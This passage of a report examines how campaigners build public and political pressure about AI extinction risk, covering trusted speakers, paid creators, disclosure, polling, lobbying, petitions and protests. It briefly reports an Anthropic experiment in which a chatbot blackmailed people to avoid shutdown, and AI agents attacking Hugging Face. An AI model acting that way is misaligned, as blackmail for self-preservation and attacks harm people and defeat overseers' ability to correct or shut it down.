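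The covert version failed largely because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen the chatbot mention a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40% still had not seen a mention. Extinction is even less likely to come up naturally in conversation. A person who wants to talk about it will usually have to raise it, and the experiment gives them no reason to hide why.

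## Whom people trust, and who pays the speakers

Viewers may reasonably wonder who paid for a video about AI that ends by asking them to contact a politician. By 2026, groups that want to slow AI down and groups that oppose regulating it were both paying creators, hoping that audiences would believe someone they already follow. Research on other subjects suggests that trusted speakers persuade people more, but that this advantage can fade within weeks.

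### Which speakers people believe

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people hear the same warning about AI from a scientist, a company head, a journalist, an entertainer or a friend. The studies so far give only hints:

- The appeal to expert opinion did worst of AI Impacts' eleven arguments.
- Warnings from company heads didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious' groups.
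- Two articles from the same magazine had very different effects in the Existential Risk Observatory's second study.
- The science presenter Hank Green recommended a video about AI to his followers, with no noticeable effect on its views.
- Friends may have an advantage over strangers, but nobody has measured it for AI.

The classic experiment on this question dates from 1951, when the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that were identical except for the named source. Some students read that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written an article on atomic submarines, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the share of students who moved towards the article's view, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, because students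 given a trusted source had partly gone back to their old opinions while the others had moved towards the article's view. Hovland and Weiss thought the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers often failed to find the delayed rise for distrusted sources, so a campaign can't rely on it.

Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and honesty. The head of an AI company knows about AI, but roughly three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run these companies. If Ruth, the retired nurse, hears about AI from a friend, she probably trusts the friend's motives but has less reason to trust their technical knowledge. The friend can make up for this by sending her something an expert wrote and admitting which parts of it they don't understand themselves.

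### Speaking against one's own interest

People discount a claim when the speaker would gain from it, and may take it more seriously when the speaker would lose. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 with statements from a convicted criminal and a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. Similarly, in a 2018 experiment on climate change, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that Republican politicians, who were speaking against their party's usual position, corrected false claims most effectively.

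Company heads who say their own products could kill everyone seem to be speaking against their interest too. But Ryan Calo, the law professor who criticised the 2023 extinction statement, thought such warnings advertise how powerful the technology is.

Employees who resign can more credibly claim to be giving something up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. His post set off what Axios called an online panic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. He left two months before his first stock options were due to vest, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

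Critics looked for another motive anyway. They pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only a little over four months, and Elon Musk wrote that it seemed like "a setup". Coxon had worked on the wording with friends and arranged for people to share the post early, but a sincere person might also do that before an important announcement. Huxiu notes that neither side produced conclusive evidence. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified much of the criticism of people who warn about AI, but concedes that many groups spreading those warnings are also well funded.

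### Paying creators to warn about AI

ControlAI reaches far more people by paying creators than through its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that the channel's videos had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Some of those viewers would have watched whatever the channels released that week, so the figures measure access to an audience, not interest in AI risk.

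Other programmes support creators for longer. The eight-week Frame Fellowship required about a dozen experienced creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. A video on job losses counted, so fellows didn't have to mention extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

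The institute also runs Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for stricter regulation with a budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu reports that the campaign's public relations firm recruits builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make posts. They need no minimum number of followers, but they work within a common framework and are paid 10 to 15 working days after they finish. A campaign can therefore pay for messages from the kind of people whom viewers trust as neighbours. A teacher who makes one of these posts may believe everything she says, but viewers could easily think she had decided to speak up on her own.

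The Center for AI Safety moved in the same direction in 2026. In June it hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, to reach people outside the technical community (Center for AI Safety, 2026). It also advertised for a social media manager to "build the amplifier network" of creators and people who cut videos into clips, as quoted by Huxiu. In October it said it had launched three initiatives to mobilise creators, the music industry and others (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

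That month its newsletter also covered the launch of Team Human, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it. The Center plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

The creators who have signed have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but far fewer people are likely to hear about the pledge, because many people subscribe to several of the channels and subscribers don't watch every video. Four channels account for about half the total: Mark Rober (83.1 million), Kurzgesagt (25.6 million), Rebecca Zamolo (23.3 million) and Preston (17.9 million). Some of the channels are also popular with children, who can't vote.

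The signers have different worries. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cites the AI agents that attacked a real company in July. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. A broad coalition is useful for a petition, but a fan who signs because Hoyos did may still not know why anyone expects people to lose control of AI.

### Paid posts against regulation

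Opponents of AI safety rules pay creators too. According to Huxiu's summary of WIRED's reporting, a group called Build American AI offered TikTok creators with medium-sized followings $5,000 a video to follow a script saying that AI safety rules would make the United States lose its technological race. The group's money comes from Leading the Future, a political committee that says it has received or been promised more than $140 million. The committee's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI said it has no organisational relationship with the committee and has given it no company money.

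Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, describes a larger and less visible operation. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money over more than a year to promote articles about AI. Most of the posts gave no sign of payment, though one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against abuses by AI companies, so it has a side in the dispute, but it explains how it reached its conclusion.

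The influencers' links passed through a tracking site before reaching the article. Many of the links on that site led to web addresses that included the name of Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the traffic. Under its 2023 terms, Urban Legend pays creators for results such as clicks. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, publicly invited others to sign up and get paid. This is strong evidence of a paid network, but it doesn't prove that every influencer received money for every post. Urban Legend declined to comment.

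The two dozen or so campaigns about AI were only roughly "pro-industry." Their most common themes were attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including sales by Nvidia. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI or supported safety measures. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, so the influencers' posts are poor evidence of their own views.

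Each side accuses the other of manufacturing public opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, called distrust of AI manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says a few donors linked to effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. That total includes money for studying and reducing the risk, so it doesn't show how much went to publicity. Paid videos also couldn't easily explain why people worried about their jobs or a nearby data centre oppose AI.

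### Sabine Hossenfelder's complaint

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about being offered money to tell her viewers that AI will kill them. According to Huxiu, the offer came from a lobbying firm that wouldn't reveal its funder. The firm had already written the script and decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. She also said that creators get paid to spread optimism about AI, and that most deals of both kinds stay secret.

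The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You*, instead attributes the offer to effective altruists who give grants for educational videos about AI risk. The two accounts could both be true if a donor was working through a firm. Neither writer names the organisation, so there is no reply to compare with Hossenfelder's version. This also makes it hard to check her claim that most deals stay secret.

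4gravitons thinks the offer was a bad idea for Hossenfelder but would have been reasonable for many other creators. Foundations and government agencies have long paid for children's television to help children learn, and nobody minds that *Sesame Street* teaches things that are already known. Hossenfelder's audience, by contrast, comes for her own judgement of whether an idea is nonsense, so a sponsor who buys that judgement is buying what her viewers value.

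The comparison works for a video explaining how developers train AI, because the facts aren't in dispute. It works less well for a video about extinction, because experts disagree and the presenter has to decide how much time to give each side. A presenter with a fixed script can't make that decision. 4gravitons doesn't discuss the script, which is the most troubling part of the offer as Huxiu describes it.

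### Disclosure, control and belief

People arguing about paid speakers often treat three separate questions as one: whether viewers know about the payment, who decides what the video contains, and whether the speaker believes what they say in it.

Green's case shows why it helps to separate them. His work with ControlAI is public, but he told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and he has also interviewed critics of the industry's hype without sponsorship. Someone who knows about the sponsorship could still wrongly assume that he shares his sponsor's fear. Conversely, a TikTok creator who secretly takes $5,000 to read a script against regulation might agree with all of it, but viewers can't allow for a payment they don't know about.

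Control can also be partial. Frame's fellows wrote their own videos but had to stay on the subject. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* describes a first week full of meetings with mentors, followed by social evenings and a final event with 100 creators, journalists and AI safety people. The participants also decided to live together. Spending eight weeks among people who share a view can influence what fellows say without anyone giving them a script, though they may also have learned a lot that their audiences would want to know.

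People disagree about how close the AI safety movement is to the big AI companies. The blog fromjason.xyz calls the Center for AI Safety a billionaire-funded lobbying group whose aims resemble those of the companies. Silicon Valley's political committees accuse the same movement of holding the companies back. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the Inquirer that some people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with them. Funding is a good reason to check a speaker's claims, but neither funding nor ties to the companies show whether those claims are true.

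Even without a sponsor, creators who earn money from views have a reason to emphasize alarming details and leave out context that makes them less alarming. Drew Spartz of the channel AI Species made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Huxiu points out that the most alarming figure from the experiment, a blackmail rate of 96%, came from a scenario in which the researchers had removed nearly every legitimate alternative. When the AI faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict with the company's goals, the rate was zero.

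### What happens when speakers disclose a payment

In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on sponsored content and found that disclosing the sponsorship generally made people more aware that they were being persuaded, more resistant to the persuasion, and less favourable towards the brand and the source. Most of this research concerns products, so a speaker who discloses a grant from a charity might lose less trust, or more if the viewer dislikes the charity.

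Many people don't notice disclosures. In a 2016 experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, fewer than one in ten readers realised an article was an advertisement, even though it was labelled. Labels in the middle of the article worked better than those at the top, and clear words such as "advertising" worked better than vague ones.

Disclosure can also change how speakers behave. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those whose incentive was kept secret suggested about $20 on average, while those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers adjusted for the bias, but not enough, so their guesses were worse with disclosure than without. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once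 the guessers had been warned. A sponsored creator could do the same, so editorial control still matters when sponsorship is disclosed.

Hiding a payment is also risky. In August 2026, several film-making creators posted videos promoting an AI company called Higgsfield. Other creators then shared what looked like offers from the company's public relations firms, and fans quickly turned on those who had made the videos, according to The Verge's *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money*. If viewers discover that someone warning them about AI has a secret sponsor, they may stop believing others who give the same warning unpaid.

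### What an unpaid speaker can offer

Nobody pays Ruth's friend to speak, so the friend can say things that would be awkward for a sponsored speaker, such as that ControlAI's best argument is convincing but its slogan overstates the case, or that a sceptic has a point. Ruth also knows the friend well enough to judge whether they panic easily, and can ask in a year whether they have changed their mind. Bringing up extinction over lunch is a little embarrassing, and the friend's willingness to do it anyway makes them seem sincere.

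Being unpaid doesn't make someone neutral. A PauseAI volunteer may care more about winning the argument than a creator who took one grant does. The friend should therefore mention any group they belong to, especially if it suggested the conversation or supplied the wording.

### Rules for someone who accepts a grant

Creators who accept money have to follow both the platform's rules and the law. YouTube requires them to declare sponsorships, endorsements and other commercial relationships by selecting a "paid promotion" button (*Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*). Viewers then see a message for the first 10 seconds of the video, though some countries require more (*Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*).

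In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission doesn't consider a platform's label enough if the disclosure is still unclear. Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025), a guide for creators, recommends saying "This video is sponsored by X" early and showing it on screen. A small logo or "Special thanks to X" at the end is risky. The Commission's guidance deals mainly with people who promote products, so it is less clear how it applies to a charity's general grant for videos about AI policy. A creator with such a grant should ask the funder what the law requires where the creator lives, and disclose the grant even if the law doesn't require it.

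A useful disclosure also says how much control the funder had over the content, which the standard label leaves out. A creator could say, "A charity that wants to slow AI down gave me $5,000 to make three videos. It didn't choose what I say, and it didn't see this video before I posted it." If the charity did either, the creator should say what it chose or saw. If a firm won't reveal whose money it is offering, the creator should turn the money down, because an honest disclosure would be impossible.

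## Whether concern turns into political pressure

People who fear AI put pressure on a government only when they vote, write to politicians or march because of it, and most have other issues to vote on. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet in a poll from the same month, 85% named the economy among the most important issues for their vote and 35% named AI. Campaigners need people to rank AI higher and then act in ways politicians notice.

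### How low AI ranks

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Newer figures from the United States seem to contradict each other. One figure, 35%, comes from an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, only 1% mentioned advances in computers or technology.

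| Poll | What respondents did | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August–October 2026 | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% (computers or technology) |
| Poll reported by Jain, around June 2026 | Named their top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Named several issues that mattered for their vote | 35% |

All three figures can be right. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Those shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five. Ruth, the retired nurse, might include AI in a list that long, but she would still say "hospital waiting times" if a pollster asked her for the single biggest problem.

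It is hard to tell whether AI has risen in the rankings. Gallup's figure was below 0.5% from May to July 2026 and 1% from August to October, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so the rise could be from four people to ten, which could easily be chance. AP-NORC's 35% is hard to compare with Seismic's much lower result because the two polls asked different questions. The economy, work, governance and safety came top in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries.

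Politicians seem to know how little AI matters to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. This was a fairly accurate reading of voters at the time, though the staff's view may have changed since the events of the summer.

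### Does AI have to be a top priority?

Wiblin thinks AI has to be near the top of a country's priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that politicians, officials and lobbyists mostly decide an issue among themselves when the public doesn't care much about it.

However, a small group can matter if its members vote on one issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and 6% of them put AI among their top two issues. If 2,000 of those 6,000 people switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin between the candidates changes by 4,000 votes, or 4 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. American gun owners have influenced politicians in this way for decades. But it works only if the candidates disagree about AI and the 2,000 voters want the same thing. People who worry about AI want everything from a ban on superintelligence to cheaper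 electricity.

Seismic looked for people who might form such a group. It sorted its respondents into 20 types by attitude and identified five that were both more worried about some aspect of AI, or about its effect on their own jobs, and more likely to take part in civic action. A campaigner with limited time could start with people like these, who may need less persuading to write a letter.

The AI issue with the most obvious political force at the moment is the construction of data centres near people's homes. According to EconoTimes, 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they opposed building an AI data centre in their community. In an October Gallup poll, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said that AI "faces a public acceptance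 test when it acquires a physical address". Superintelligence has no local site to oppose, so campaigners against it have to give people some other decision to influence.

### Contacting representatives

Political scientists have tested whether legislators change their votes when constituents contact them. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes an experiment in New Hampshire, where supporters of two groups that wanted a law against smoking in workplaces emailed randomly chosen members of the state's House of Representatives. Bergan estimated that the emails had a substantial effect on how members voted. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, reports a similar experiment in Michigan, using phone calls about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

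These results are encouraging for something that takes an hour. But a member of New Hampshire's House represented about 3,300 people at the time, while a member of the US House represents more than 700,000 and hears from far more of them. Also, few legislators had a strong reason to oppose a bill against bullying, whereas a bill to restrict AI companies would face opposition from political committees that the industry funds. Lobbying often fails, too. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect.

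Another experiment suggests why contact might work. Before a 2008 vote on a spending plan in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters across the state and sent a randomly chosen half of its 70 House members the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Some politicians evidently don't know what their voters think about a particular bill and will take it into account if they find out. Telling them should matter more for AI legislation, which is new and technical, than for abortion or guns.

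The form of the message also seems to matter. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, asked congressional staff what would influence an undecided member (*Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill*, 2011). Nearly all thought a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence. Close to nine in ten thought the same of an individually written email, but only about half did of identical form emails. Staff have a reason to say they listen to constituents, so the gap between the two kinds of email is more informative than either figure.

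It is hard to generate a large volume of messages to every legislator. The Siliconversations video prompted roughly 2,000 emails. If Americans had sent all of them to the House of Representatives, each of its 435 members would have received fewer than five on average. Ten people in one district who each wrote a letter and then asked for a meeting together would be more noticeable to their member than those few emails.

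Ruth could write something like this:

"I live in your district and worked as a nurse for 35 years. I'm worried that companies are building AI systems they may not be able to control. No hospital would let me give a patient a drug that only its manufacturer had tested. Will you support the bill requiring independent tests of the most powerful AI systems before release, and if not, why not?"

In the letter, she shows that she is a constituent, gives a reason that nobody else would have written, names one decision, and asks a question that a standard reply won't answer. She should give the number of a real bill and check that it is still under consideration.

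Local officials are easier to reach and may welcome help understanding AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023. Fifty-two per cent did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. These figures are more than three years old, and many officials have since had to decide whether to allow a data centre. Local officials can't negotiate a treaty, but they sometimes influence higher levels of government, as when Seattle's guidelines on AI influenced Washington state law.

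### Petitions and pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, but no government imposed a prohibition. Both received wide press coverage, so they probably did more for awareness than for policy.

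The 1,800 signatures that helped stop a data centre in Pennsylvania achieved more than a petition addressed to the whole world, which has no specific officials to put pressure on. The Pennsylvania signatures went to a small town's officials, who had one decision to make, and the signers were a large share of the people who could vote them out.

Some petitions have a formal effect. The British government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate on any that gets 100,000. The European Commission must reply to a citizens' initiative that gets a million signatures from at least seven countries. The government or Commission doesn't have to change any law, but it does have to state a position, which campaigners can then quote. For someone in Britain with five minutes to spend on AI risk, an official petition is therefore a better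 first choice than a private one.

Petitions also help campaigners find supporters. The historian and political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that nineteenth-century campaigners against slavery used them this way, because carrying a petition from door to door let them talk to people and collect a list of sympathisers. Team Human's pledge could do the same if someone writes to the signers afterwards and asks them to do something harder.

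But signing can replace further action. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kristofferson, White and Peloza found that people who gave a cause a small token of support in private were more willing to help it later than those who did so in public. The researchers suggest that public supporters had already satisfied their wish to look good. Yet keeping signatures private would prevent hesitant people from seeing who has signed and following them. A campaign could publish the names and ask each signer privately for the next step, preferably within a few days.

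Politicians' signatures are more valuable because each signer can vote in a legislature. ControlAI has collected them in Britain and Canada, and its volunteers can now ask members who signed a statement about extinction to support a particular bill. But until such a bill comes to a vote, nobody can tell how many signers meant what they signed.

### Protest

AI protests have been small. PauseAI brought about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and its joint march with Pull the Plug drew about 300 in February 2026. The protesters at DeepMind accused Google of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI had organised. The letter resulted from the campaign, but PauseAI also contacted the politicians directly and might have got their signatures without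 a protest.

Research on much larger protests shows that they can change votes. This effect is hard to measure because places with big protests usually have many people who already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by comparing rainy and dry places on 15 April 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain that day kept people at home but had nothing to do with local opinion. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger, the movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively.

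Trippenbach and colleagues cite Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of American civil rights protests, as evidence that movements can put issues on the political agenda. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. In experiments on other causes, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, reduced support for a movement even among people who sympathised with its aims.

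The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, more than a thousand times as many as the London march, so we can't judge from these results what 300 people achieve. Organisers can learn more from *Demonstrating Power* (2017), in which Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report on a protest. Large numbers and a united message did the most to persuade them. Groups that fear extinction can draw a bigger crowd by marching with groups that oppose data centres, but this makes their message less united. The groups could agree on one demand, such as independent testing, and print it on every placard.

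### What public pressure has changed so far

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general, Republican governors, children's charities and musicians all objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Campaigners can reasonably count this as a success. But many of the objectors were officials defending their own powers, and the vote became so lopsided only after a compromise between two Republican senators fell apart. Most of the public argument was about children, artists and states' rights rather than extinction.

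California is a better test of whether popular support is enough. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful AI systems take precautions against catastrophe. Polls commissioned by its supporters found large majorities in favour, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Public opinion hadn't obviously changed in the meantime, but the new bill was less demanding, followed the advice of experts Newsom had appointed, and had Anthropic's support. This fits the claim that insiders settle the details when few people base their vote on an issue.

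Companies have responded to particular harms. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bereaved parents had spoken publicly about their children's deaths and sued the company, and federal regulators were asking questions. The parents' anger clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how much the company would have done if they had not sued.

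At the federal level, concern has so far had less effect. President Trump still resists a slowdown, although Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of AI companies want one so that regulation can catch up. The executives may have changed their tone because of the attack on Hugging Face, or because they could be sued over another attack, rather than because of campaigning.

### If events change minds, is outreach useless?

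Hatz and colleagues show most clearly how much opinion can shift around a major event. They surveyed 524 local officials in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. None of the articles, videos or conversations tested in experiments on AI risk has had an effect close to 18 points on a whole population.

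The second survey came after both ChatGPT's release and the open letter calling for a pause, and it overlapped with the extinction statement. Officials had therefore encountered a new technology and a series of warnings about it at almost the same time. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT, so their findings are weak evidence that campaigners should wait for the next incident.

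People also have to hear about an event before it can affect them. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard of it. Ruth's friend can make sure that Ruth hears about incidents like this.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same incident. Someone who hears about the Hugging Face incident could decide that companies need better computer security, that OpenAI is careless, that America must build stronger AI before China does, or that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Each conclusion would lead to a different request to Congress. In September 2026, YouGov found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, although both had lived through the same events that summer. Something besides the events must explain that gap, but it may be party leaders and news channels rather than campaigners.

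Responses to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan suggest that decades of campaigning can determine what a government does in the weeks after a disaster. Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, while Britain went on planning new ones. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and the Green Party that grew out of it had a policy ready. However, the German government had only recently weakened a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, and an important state election was two weeks away. We can't tell from two countries which of these mattered most.

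Researchers could test the idea directly. Suppose they recruit 4,000 people and teach half of them, chosen at random, why an AI system might exceed its instructions. They ask everyone whether they support an international halt to superintelligence, wait for the next serious incident, and ask again:

| Group | Support before the incident | Support after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught beforehand | 42% | 55% | +13 points |
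| Not taught | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

In this imaginary result, the incident moved the taught group by 8 points more than the other (13 − 5 = 8). The lesson had little effect at first, and researchers running an ordinary study would have judged it a failure, but it influenced how people interpreted the later incident. If both groups had moved by 5 points, the lesson would have made no difference to how they responded to the incident. Researchers should also ask what people think caused the incident and whether they have contacted anyone about it, since the argument is about interpretation and action as well as support for a policy. No one appears to have published such a study on AI.

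Campaigners could collect similar evidence with little extra effort. A group that plans to brief 100 legislators can do so in random order. If an incident happens when it has briefed only 50, it can compare what the briefed and unbriefed legislators say in public and how they vote. A local group could do the same with towns where it plans to give talks, and count the letters each town's representative receives.

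The timing of outreach would then matter a lot. Persuasion often fades within months, so the effect of last year's outreach may be gone by the time an event draws public attention. A group that already has a short explanation, a list of supporters and a specific request can use all three that week.
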